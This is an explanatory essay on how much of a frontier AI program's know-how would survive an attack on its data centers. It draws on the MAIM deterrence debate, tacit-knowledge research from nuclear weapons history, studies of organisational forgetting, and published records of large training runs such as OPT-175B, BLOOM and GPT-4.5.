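# Researchers and Their Know-How: What Survives When an AI Program Loses Its Facilities

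## What an AI program consists of and what an attack on its facilities would leave

A frontier AI program is an organisation's whole effort to build AI models at or near the best current level of capability. These organisations are called frontier labs, and most of them are companies. They depend on compute, the computing power that specialised AI chips supply in data centers. Because data centers are large, expensive and hard to hide, writers on military strategy have begun to ask what would happen to a program that lost them in an attack. Most of the staff would probably survive, since researchers generally work in offices away from the chips. How much of the program would survive with them is an open question. There is no direct evidence, because no frontier lab has yet lost its data centers or its researchers to an attack.

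### How a lab makes a model

A training run is the weeks or months of continuous computation that produce a model, and preparation starts well before it. Engineers collect text, code and other material, throw out duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. Meanwhile, researchers choose an architecture (the mathematical layout of the model) and many settings, mostly by training small models and extrapolating to the large one. The data mixture, the architecture, the settings and the order of the stages together make up the training recipe.

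The first and usually longest stage, pretraining, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software then computes a penalty, the loss, which for a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really followed. If the model gave that token one chance in four, the loss is about 1.39; at nine chances in ten it falls to about 0.11. A model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and after each batch of text the software nudges every weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

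new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Thousands of chips carry out this procedure in parallel over trillions of tokens. Some chips fail during the run, and the loss sometimes jumps when it should be falling. The software therefore saves complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so the team can go back to the last good one.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the lab trains it on examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks and reinforces the attempts that score highly. Staff test the model for ability and safety, and often send it back for more training. The end product is a set of files holding the weights, plus the software that runs them.

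### The five parts of a program

An AI program can be divided into five parts: chips and data centers; weights and data; code and written records; individual skill; and the working team. These parts differ in how a lab can copy, lose and recover them, which affects what an attack would leave.

A data center can't be copied like a file, so if an attack destroys one, the owner must buy new chips, find or build a building, and secure the electricity to run it. Weights and data are files that a lab can copy cheaply, and it loses them only if the same attack can damage every copy. It must then train the model or gather the data again. Code and written records are even easier to copy and can be lost in the same way, but a lab without a copy can recover them only as fast as people can remember and rewrite them. People pass on individual skills through teaching and practice. A lab loses a skill when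 the person who has it dies, leaves or falls out of practice, and replaces it through hiring and training. A working team has its members' skills and also their knowledge of who knows what and whose judgment to trust. A lab can move a team but can hardly duplicate it, and can lose it even if every member survives. To replace it, the lab needs people to work together for some time.

Economists call buildings and equipment physical capital, and people and their skills human capital. Weights and code don't fit well in either category. They remain usable without the skilled people who made them, and although they are stored on physical machines, they don't depend on any particular one.

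An attack on data centers alone would thus destroy the chips and any files not copied elsewhere. In March 2026, for example, Iranian drones struck data centers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. According to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), the company said six months later that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, and Amazon was working to replace the damaged infrastructure.

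Duplication within the region was not always enough. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the Bahrain damage spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. The recovery also relied on working data centers elsewhere that had spare capacity. A bank needs only a modest number of servers to move its payment system, but a frontier lab would need many thousands of AI chips at once, in a market where one Amazon partner described capacity to Haranas as scarce. The Gulf case is therefore good evidence about whether files survive, but weak evidence about how quickly a lab could resume training.

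### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Know-how here means everything a team needs to know to train a frontier model. Part of it is explicit knowledge, recorded in words, code, formulas or data, which others can copy without help from the people who produced it. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people have not written down and perhaps cannot.

A bread recipe gives the quantities, times and oven temperature, and anyone can copy it. An experienced baker can also tell by pressing the dough that it needs another ten minutes, but would have trouble explaining to a beginner what they felt. Training a model also takes both kinds of knowledge. The step size is explicit because it is written in a settings file. But if the loss jumps in the third week, engineers have to judge whether it will settle by itself or comes from a bad batch of data or a faulty chip, and waiting too long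 wastes expensive computation. They decide partly from measurements and partly from having watched many earlier jumps.

The effect of an attack on a program depends partly on whether its engineers' unrecorded knowledge could be written down. If they simply never found the time to record it, a good logbook or a patient interviewer could capture much of it. Tacit knowledge, which can't readily be written down, stays only with the people who hold it. If most of the know-how for frontier training were explicit, competent newcomers could carry on with the surviving files and enough chips. If a large share were tacit, those files might be of little use without their authors, and the survival of the staff would matter much more.

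### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The question matters strategically because some analysts expect states to attack each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this expectation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. Rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so they would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and states that foresaw this would hold back.

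The sabotage would climb a ladder, from covert interference through open cyberattacks to physical attacks, with wider hostilities beyond. The physical attacks in this scheme are on data centers and the power that feeds them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviewed the debate and drew up a longer list of possible actions, partly from the paper and partly from his own thinking, and that list does include attacks on researchers. ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence.)

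Several of the objections concern deterrence in general. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A threat to bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed country may also look like a bluff, given the risk of nuclear escalation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the concern that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough to know when to act. This would be a serious problem if *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is right that such a regime is stable only when each side has enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the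 situation would be dangerously unstable.

Other objections concern what survives an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild destroyed data centers and move training to other sites. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, argues that sabotage would probably delay a project but not prevent its success. The essay does not speak for the institute. It reasons that developers can return to an earlier checkpoint if someone corrupts a training run, and that an attacker would struggle to reach enough of the hardware. Its author had taken part in tabletop exercises and had yet to see one in which espionage, cyberattack or even physical strikes halted AI development, but admits that the sample is small. The exercises also reflect what players and referees believed, so they are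 weak evidence about real programs. More fundamentally, the essay argues that a state that thinks world dominance is at stake will not give up merely because success may take longer.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that a state would be essentially as badly off halting its program as losing it to an attack, so it may as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They name one red line, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors, and say that by most projections this process would take months to years, enough time for rivals to respond. They also say that deterrence has often worked with vague thresholds. They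 think frontier projects are easy to hurt at present because the hardware costs billions of dollars, the buildings are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would consume resources that a racing state wants for research.

On delay, they give ground and say it does not matter. MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be useful, in their view; it has to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. That is a coherent answer to the charge that sabotage only postpones. It makes the whole proposal depend, however, on how long the postponement lasts, and the essay offers no estimate of how long a lab would need to recover from the loss of its data centers. (Modellers have since tried to supply one for strikes on compute.)

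Delaney is one of the few participants to put a number on the overall argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if America alone built superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. Multiplying them treats the three judgments as largely independent, although Delaney himself notes that China's willingness to attack depends partly on how it expects Washington to react. The figure is best read as one informed person's doubt that MAIM will take hold.

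Some RAND analysts seek stability through resilience rather than the threat of attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. If know-how survives the loss of facilities, an attack causes a shorter delay. That is a drawback for a MAIM strategist, but an advocate of resilience would see it as a reason for a rival not to attack.

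### From survival to setback

The critics are surely right that a state can rebuild its data centers, but they assume that somebody will still know how to train a frontier model in them. That assumption contains three separate claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

A program's ability to rebuild after an attack depends partly on whether its researchers survive, whether they keep working together, and whether they know enough. A count of survivors would settle only the first. An attack on a data center may kill few researchers, but a state that wants to stop a program might also target its scientists, as states have done with weapons programs. Survivors may emigrate, join another employer or drift into other work during the months when there are no chips to train on, and a team may stop functioning even while everyone is still on the payroll. Whether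 they know enough to rebuild depends on how much of the know-how was tacit, which records survived, and whether the new equipment is similar enough to the old for their experience to apply.

Even a program that rebuilds completely loses time. This is usually measured by the setback, which is how much later the program reaches a stated goal than it would have without the loss of its facilities. If a lab would have finished a model in month 12 but finishes it in month 30 after an attack, the setback is 18 months.

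Under this definition, the length of a setback depends on the stated goal. Suppose a lab loses all its data centers but keeps copies of its weights. If the goal is to put its existing model back into service, the setback lasts until the lab can rent enough chips, perhaps a few weeks. Training a better model requires far more chips for months. If the goal is to train that better model before a rival does, the lab may fail permanently, even if it later trains the model it had planned. MIRI's distinction between delay and denial fits this definition, since denial is a setback that never ends.

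Algorithmic efficiency improves from year to year, which reduces the compute a lab needs to reach a given capability. A lab that wants only to regain its old level may therefore need fewer chips than it lost. Without the attack, the same improvement would have carried the lab further, but nobody can observe how far. Analysts have to estimate when the undamaged program would have reached its goal. If they accept an official schedule that was already slipping, they will blame the attack for delays that the program itself caused.

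## Historical research on whether technical know-how can be lost

Since the 1970s, sociologists of science have studied how much written instructions help people who have never done the work. They first studied laboratories that were copying each other's equipment, and later nuclear weapons. Their findings bear on how useful a program's files would be without its staff and, in one or two cases, on how well experienced people can start again.

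### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at much higher pressure than earlier designs. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories as they tried to build their own (*The TEA Set*, 1974).

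He met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished internal reports. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and staff exchanges, and every laboratory that taught another already had a working laser. Twice, scientists told him they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

Secrecy accounts for part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows you have done the work but never gives enough detail for anyone to repeat it. Researchers at rival universities answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. More candid papers would have solved that problem, but the experts also misunderstood their own machines. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be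 machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Even complete instructions would have repeated the mistake about precision, because the people writing them believed it.

Collins acknowledged that he had picked a favourable case. The field was so new that none of the scientists had absorbed the relevant skills during their training. His subjects were also beginners, and a team of veterans returning after an interruption would start from a much better position.

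### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge given earlier is essentially theirs.

The argument is that explicit knowledge stored by many people will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge decays without practice and dies out if nobody learns it from those who have it. Anyone who wants it back must then recreate it, which may be no easier than creating it was the first time. So if designing a bomb takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, and all design stopped for perhaps two generations, the bomb would have been uninvented in the sense that future builders would have to reinvent it, because they could not simply follow the surviving documents.

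The argument depends on that "if", which MacKenzie and Spinardi examined first at wartime Los Alamos, where American and British scientists built the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists already had the basic idea and most of the nuclear physics. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan called for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. One of the worst surprises came from a gap in explicit knowledge. Plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny early samples, which ruled out the intended plutonium design. Most of the other trouble came from practical engineering that the physicists had taken for granted. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that some of what was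 missing may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, rather than tacit skill.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s these laboratories had put a great deal of knowledge into computer programs, each typically 100,000 to a million lines long. Yet designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured force of an explosion came within 25 percent of it. They relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a calculation to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

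Weapons designers had a motive for talking this way. Many of them opposed a ban on tests, and a ban looks dangerous if only people with experience of testing can vouch for a bomb. But MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgment. Nor did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the computer programs. This makes the testimony more believable, but nearly all of it concerns advanced weapons built close to the limits of what works, and simpler designs leave more room for error.

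Two later nuclear programs set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, each with a different part of the American know-how. The Soviet project had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos, but nobody in the project had worked there. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. They had left their written records in America, so they put together a manual from memory.

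| Program | What it had from earlier programs | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed description of the bomb, no veterans | 1945–1949 |
| Britain | Over twenty veterans, a manual written from memory | 1947–1952 |
| France | Veterans of producing nuclear material, none of weapon design | 1955–1960 |
| China | Soviet training and industrial help, little on weapon design | about 1955–1964 |

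Neither the Soviet Union nor Britain found it easy to copy the American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. In Britain, the first plans for an atomic research establishment assumed fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the program had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British veterans of Los Alamos could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but no group of twenty had worked on everything there, and they did not know how to process some of the materials.

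The table doesn't show how many years each country lost to missing tacit knowledge, because each also had to build an industry to produce nuclear material, and they differed in wealth and urgency. Stalin gave his project the highest priority, while the British project struggled to get skilled staff released from other departments. For the same reasons, the table doesn't show whether papers or people are worth more. Still, of all the cases here, Britain's is the closest to a frontier lab whose researchers survive without their files or facilities, and Britain took five years to repeat what had originally taken three.

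Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test of design skill because it could draw on the national stock of nuclear material. It opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents but with few people who had designed a bomb. Its first two tests failed, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. These failures may partly reflect Livermore's deliberate choice to try something new instead of copying. MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that, as far as they could establish, every overseas program succeeded in its first test, which is evidence against the need for prior design experience.

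They therefore hedge their conclusion. Future builders would know that a bomb is possible, and the nuclear power industry and conventional weapons makers would preserve many related skills. A crude weapon might also need less skill than the ambitious programs of the past. Uninvention would therefore require strict control of nuclear material as well as a long halt in design. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea to the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that sustains a nuclear arsenal. He concedes that a state determined to rebuild at any cost would probably manage it. In the terms used earlier, losing tacit knowledge lengthens a setback but does not amount to denial.

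### Programs that managed without it

The best-known evidence against the need for special skill predates the theory. From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, ran the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory hired three physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified information. The design had to be credible enough to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations", according to the project's aim as quoted in Nautilus's *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

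The Nth Country Experiment succeeded. Its participants later told journalists they had learned that their device, if built, would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's…* (2003), which summarises this result, the organisers concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Outsiders can't check much of this because the official account, Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), is still heavily censored.

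Three beginners did in three years roughly what Oppenheimer had once expected of half a dozen physicists. However, they produced only a design on paper, and most of the 3,000 people at Los Alamos had worked on the steps that follow a design. The three also had the advantage of knowing that atomic bombs work, which the Manhattan Project lacked. The experiment is strong evidence that newcomers can recover the theory from public sources, but it doesn't show how long they, or a larger team, would have needed to build a bomb.

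Michael Dennis, a historian writing in the CIA's journal in 2013, took a middle position. In Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a program without tacit knowledge is one that will fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. He relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi for his history, so he shouldn't count as a second witness to the same events. (He does not always match them. He gives the United States only 50 fully skilled designers at the height of the Cold War, while an interviewee of theirs put the peak at 80, around 1976, and the figure for the late 1980s at about 50.)

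Dennis usefully observes that equipment can replace skill. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, a laboratory typically depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, laboratories could buy a machine and learn to operate it. Engineers had removed the need for the technician's knowledge without anyone having to write it all down. The amount of tacit knowledge in a field therefore changes over time, and a finding from 1945 or 1971 may not hold for the same task today.

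A program can sometimes recover a missing detail without losing much time or equipment. Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) describes Iranian engineers who had ample written information on building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet many of their machines broke apart. They eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced them. The engineers lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before finding the cause, but it was then explicit knowledge that could be stated in one sentence. How far a missing detail sets a program back seems to depend a great deal on how soon failures become visible and how many the team can withstand.

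Carrigan also found that successful nuclear programs almost never recruited their scientists from abroad. They used their own nationals and sent many of the first generation to foreign laboratories for training. States could evidently develop the expertise they lacked if they had capable graduates and several years to train them.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and most designers who learned their trade through testing have since retired. The laboratories turned to powerful simulations and to experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, written for the Institute for Advanced Study, reports that the facilities for this work helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation. It also reports senior managers' view that the reliability of the weapons still rests, in the end, on expert judgment. So judgment survived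 in some form, but the country had spent heavily to keep people practising. The long and complete halt that MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined has never happened.

### Fogbank

The clearest known loss of weapons know-how concerned a single classified material, code-named Fogbank, in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. A government plant stopped making Fogbank in 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, needed more of it when it decided to refurbish the W76.

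The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the case in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how the plant made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. The auditors attributed $69 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year to the problem, and they blamed poor management of a risk the agency had known about.

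On that account, the knowledge of how to make Fogbank was lost through bad filing and an ageing workforce. Los Alamos published a different explanation the same year in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. Engineers had pieced the old process together and built a new facility, but their product was not equivalent to the original. They eventually found that the modern process cleaned one of the raw materials more thoroughly, which removed an impurity that the original workers had depended on without knowing it.

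Better records or a few veterans on the staff would have saved time, but they would not have solved the problem, because nobody had ever known that an impurity in the old supply of material mattered. The laser's inventors had likewise not understood a tolerance that the banister-rail electrodes revealed. Once the new team had identified the impurity, they could control it deliberately, so they came to understand the process better than the people who had first run it.

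Losing the know-how to make Fogbank did less damage than the case's fame suggests. The United States recovered the process after nearly two decades without production, with few records and hardly any of the original staff. The effort caused a delay of about a year and cost little relative to the country's weapons budget. But Fogbank was one material in a program that was otherwise intact. If a program had to recover many such processes at once, faults in one might hide faults in the others.

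### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to put a rate on forgetting. They start from the learning curve, the observation that a factory needs less labour per unit as it gains experience. The usual measure of experience is everything the factory has made so far, which can only grow. To allow for forgetting, a researcher lets a fraction *d* of the stock fade each month:

experience now = (1 − *d*) × experience last month + new output

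The researcher then looks for the value of *d* that best explains how productivity moved, particularly after production slowed.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, did this for the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They arrived at a startling rate of about 25 percent a month. Peter Thompson returned to the same ships in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), with new data and a modified model, and got roughly 4 to 6 percent. The difference between those estimates is enormous once it compounds. If production stops, the share of experience left after *n* months is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. At 4 percent a month:

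0.96¹² ≈ 0.61

About 61 percent is left after a year. At a loss of 25 percent a month, 3 percent would be left, and the yard would practically be starting over.

Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) supports the lower rate. He studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner whose output fell sharply in the mid-1970s. Labour per aircraft went up, when it should have kept falling with experience. Benkard allowed for Lockheed's introduction of a new version of the plane and still estimated a loss of about 4 percent a month. He saw layoffs and staff turnover as a likely cause. It is reassuring that two studies of different industries found a figure near 4 percent, but both inferred forgetting from hours of labour, which could also have risen because of other changes that slowed work.

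Losing 39 percent of experience also raises the labour needed per unit by much less than 39 percent. If each doubling of experience cuts labour per unit by 20 percent, a typical learning curve in manufacturing, then labour is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.32. A factory with 61 percent of its old stock of experience would need about 17 percent more labour per unit than before, and one with 3 percent would need about three times as much as before. In the earlier example of an 18-month setback, the lower rate leaves 48 percent of the experience, so labour per unit rises by about a quarter.

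### Which findings carry over to AI

Applying the rate of 4 percent a month to a frontier lab would be a mistake. Shipyards and aircraft factories employed thousands of manual workers, many of whom left when output fell and took much of the experience with them. An AI lab mostly produces software. Code doesn't deteriorate with disuse, and a copied settings file is identical to the original, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees doubted that two warheads built to the same drawings were ever quite the same. An AI lab also needs less work to turn a written design into a working product than the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment would have needed. A fully detailed training recipe, with its code and data, is close to a working product if the chips to run it are available.

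AI research seems to resemble weapons design most in its reliance on judgment. Weapons designers had to decide how far to trust a simulation of an explosion they could rarely set off, and AI researchers must decide how far to trust settings chosen on small models when they train a very large one. But AI researchers get far more practice, because they can run small experiments constantly and measure almost anything during training, whereas a bomb destroys the instruments next to it. In this respect they are more like the Iranian centrifuge engineers, who could break things, look at the pieces and try again, than like the warhead designers. Relearning by trial and error does require compute, however, which an attack on data centers would take away. A lab could keep its researchers in practice if it could still rent a modest number of chips, but without any chips they could only study old logs.

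The lesson of Fogbank probably applies to AI too. A training run may succeed for reasons that nobody on the team has noticed, for instance because a crude filter let through some odd but useful kind of text. Engineers rebuilding the data with a better filter would remove that text, and the surviving staff would not know what had gone wrong. Surviving copies of the data and code protect against this, while surviving staff do not. How much else the files would preserve depends on what AI teams write down, and some records of training runs are now public.

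AI know-how can lose much of its value even if nobody forgets it, and the nuclear cases offer little help on this point. A state that recovers the know-how for a 1980s warhead can build one that still works, but a frontier lab that recovers its methods after two years may find that they produce a model nobody wants, because its rivals have found better methods in the meantime. Preserving the old methods perfectly is therefore less important for the lab than for a weapons laboratory, since the lab would soon have replaced parts of them anyway. The researchers' ability to invent new methods matters more, as does whether they can keep up with the field while they have no large cluster to train on.

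## What records of training runs show about the know-how involved

Outsiders can't read a frontier lab's internal documents, but some teams have described their training runs in papers, logbooks and talks. In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded conversation with three of the people who trained GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Long quotations from the conversation appear in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary, and in *GPT 4.5*, a technical reader's annotated extracts.

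OpenAI's staff talked freely about broken hardware and a bug in someone else's software, but said little about the model's design or data, which competitors could have used. Researchers who publish nearly everything, including the full training recipe, have usually worked on models some way behind the frontier, so they have not faced the problems of the largest runs.

### Preparing and launching GPT-4.5

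OpenAI started the project about two years before the release, knowing that a large new cluster of chips was coming. It wanted a model that staff loosely described as ten times smarter than GPT-4. Staff worked for about a year before the main training run began, and spent part of that time on large trial runs meant to expose problems early.

*Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the fullest description of these trials, but it is a consulting firm's column written with help from AI, which makes it weaker evidence than the quotations. According to the column, the team started from a configuration it knew to be stable, close to GPT-4's, and added changes one at a time. The team checked whether each improvement lasted as the models grew, since some gains in small models shrink or reverse in large ones. Six to nine months before the launch, it ran another large trial to test whether the model's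 design suited the machines it would run on.

GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one cluster could supply, so OpenAI spread the run over several. To do this, engineers had to change how the software that had trained GPT-4 handled the state of the run, meaning the weights and the other numbers needed to continue training.

OpenAI then launched the run with known problems still unsolved, because fixing everything first would have taken too long. Failures were frequent at the start, partly because the hardware was new, and became much rarer as the team learned how it behaved. One speaker recalled that the estimated time to completion was initially about two years. The estimate fell to a realistic length as engineers fixed the worst problems while the model was training.

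### Training recipes

A lab must write down most of its training recipe, because the software can't run without it. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI kept GPT-4.5's recipe private, including the number of weights, architecture, training data and training methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) mentions "new supervision techniques" combined with established ones, but too vaguely for anyone to copy them.

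Meta was much more open about OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it built in 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta promised to release all its notes on the development process, including the full logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of layers, the batch size, the spread of the random starting weights, and the planned step size at each point in the run. It also gives reasons for some choices, such as leaving out parts of a public text collection because tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights suggested that those parts made training unstable.

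The team departed slightly from its planned recipe during training. Several times the loss diverged, meaning that it climbed and did not come back down. The team found that it could usually recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a smaller step size, but it had to choose a checkpoint early enough to avoid repeating the failure and late enough to avoid wasting computation.

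The chips stored many numbers in a compact format that rounds very small values to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before computing the gradients, and adjusted the factor automatically. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash towards zero while the signals in the model's last layer grew sharply. They therefore chose checkpoints to restart from at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which those signals would shrink.

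This is a good example of engineers turning judgment into explicit knowledge. They presumably began with a feeling that some checkpoints were healthier than others and ended with a test a newcomer could apply. They also recorded what had not worked, which a settings file would not show. Switching to a simpler method of updating the weights soon stalled progress, and resetting the scaling factor rescued the run only some of the time.

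Anyone with the logbook could copy the step sizes Meta used, including every emergency reduction. But on different chips or slightly different data, the loss might diverge at other points, so the copied reductions would come at the wrong times. The engineers would then need the rule for choosing checkpoints more than the old schedule.

Other teams have needed less of this kind of rescue work. BLOOM, a multilingual model of about the same size, came from the open research collaboration BigScience, also in 2022. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the run had only one loss spike, from which the model quickly recovered, and required less human intervention than comparable projects. The know-how behind a training recipe also includes knowing when to change it. During training, new research on how much data a large model needs persuaded the BLOOM researchers to extend the planned run by 25 billion tokens.

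A finished recipe also leaves out most of the work that went into choosing it. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* gives figures for Tülu 3, an open post-training project that ran from July to November 2024. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, hundreds of them from experimental runs. Roughly 80 percent of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. A colleague who wants to change a choice in the published recipe needs to know what else the team tried, and that information is in experiment logs, if anybody kept them, and in people's memories.

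A surviving team with its files intact could probably restore an old training recipe almost perfectly, but recipes quickly become outdated. GPT-5 followed GPT-4.5 within seven months, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says it probably used less training compute because OpenAI had shifted its focus to post-training on a smaller model.

### Infrastructure engineering

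Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working on the same calculation. The chips usually advance in step, so one broken chip stops the others. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion weights, describes how the team handled failures on a cluster of 480 chips. The team kept four spare servers alongside the 60 in use. When a server failed, engineers swapped in a spare and restarted the run from the latest checkpoint.

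The time lost to a failure depends partly on how often the software saves a checkpoint. A failure may come at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. BLOOM's team saved a checkpoint every three hours, which implies an average loss of an hour and a half. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training runs, gives the same figure for BLOOM. It also puts recovery at another 5 to 10 hours per failure, which is hard to reconcile with the BLOOM team's statement that spare servers took over automatically and the failures barely slowed training.

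Three of the open records allow a rough comparison. The last column shows the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, divided by the number of interruptions.

| Model and source | Chips | Interruptions reported | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues | 992 | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months | About 14,000 |
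| BLOOM, *BLOOM* | 384 | One or two chip failures a week | 32,000–65,000 |
| K2, *LLM360 K2* | 480 | Hardware problems almost every week | About 80,000, if one a week |

The teams counted different things, so the table can't show whose cluster was best. It does show why scale causes trouble. If each chip is as reliable as before and failures are independent,

hours between interruptions = chip-hours per interruption ÷ number of chips

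A run on 100,000 chips with these failure rates would stop every 8 to 48 minutes. If it saved a checkpoint every three hours, it would hardly ever reach the next checkpoint before failing. Engineers would have to save checkpoints much more often, keep more spares, and rewrite the software so that most faults no longer stopped the run. OpenAI's staff said that GPT-4.5 was at the limit of what their previous system could have kept running, and that another tenfold increase would require new ways of tolerating faults.

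Failures can take up a large share of the schedule. According to *OPT-175B*, a researcher's notes on Meta's logbook, the training job was running only 51.7 to 58.9 percent of the time. Hardware usually causes most of the failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites Meta's report on Llama 3, a later model, as finding that hardware caused 78 percent of the failures in pretraining.

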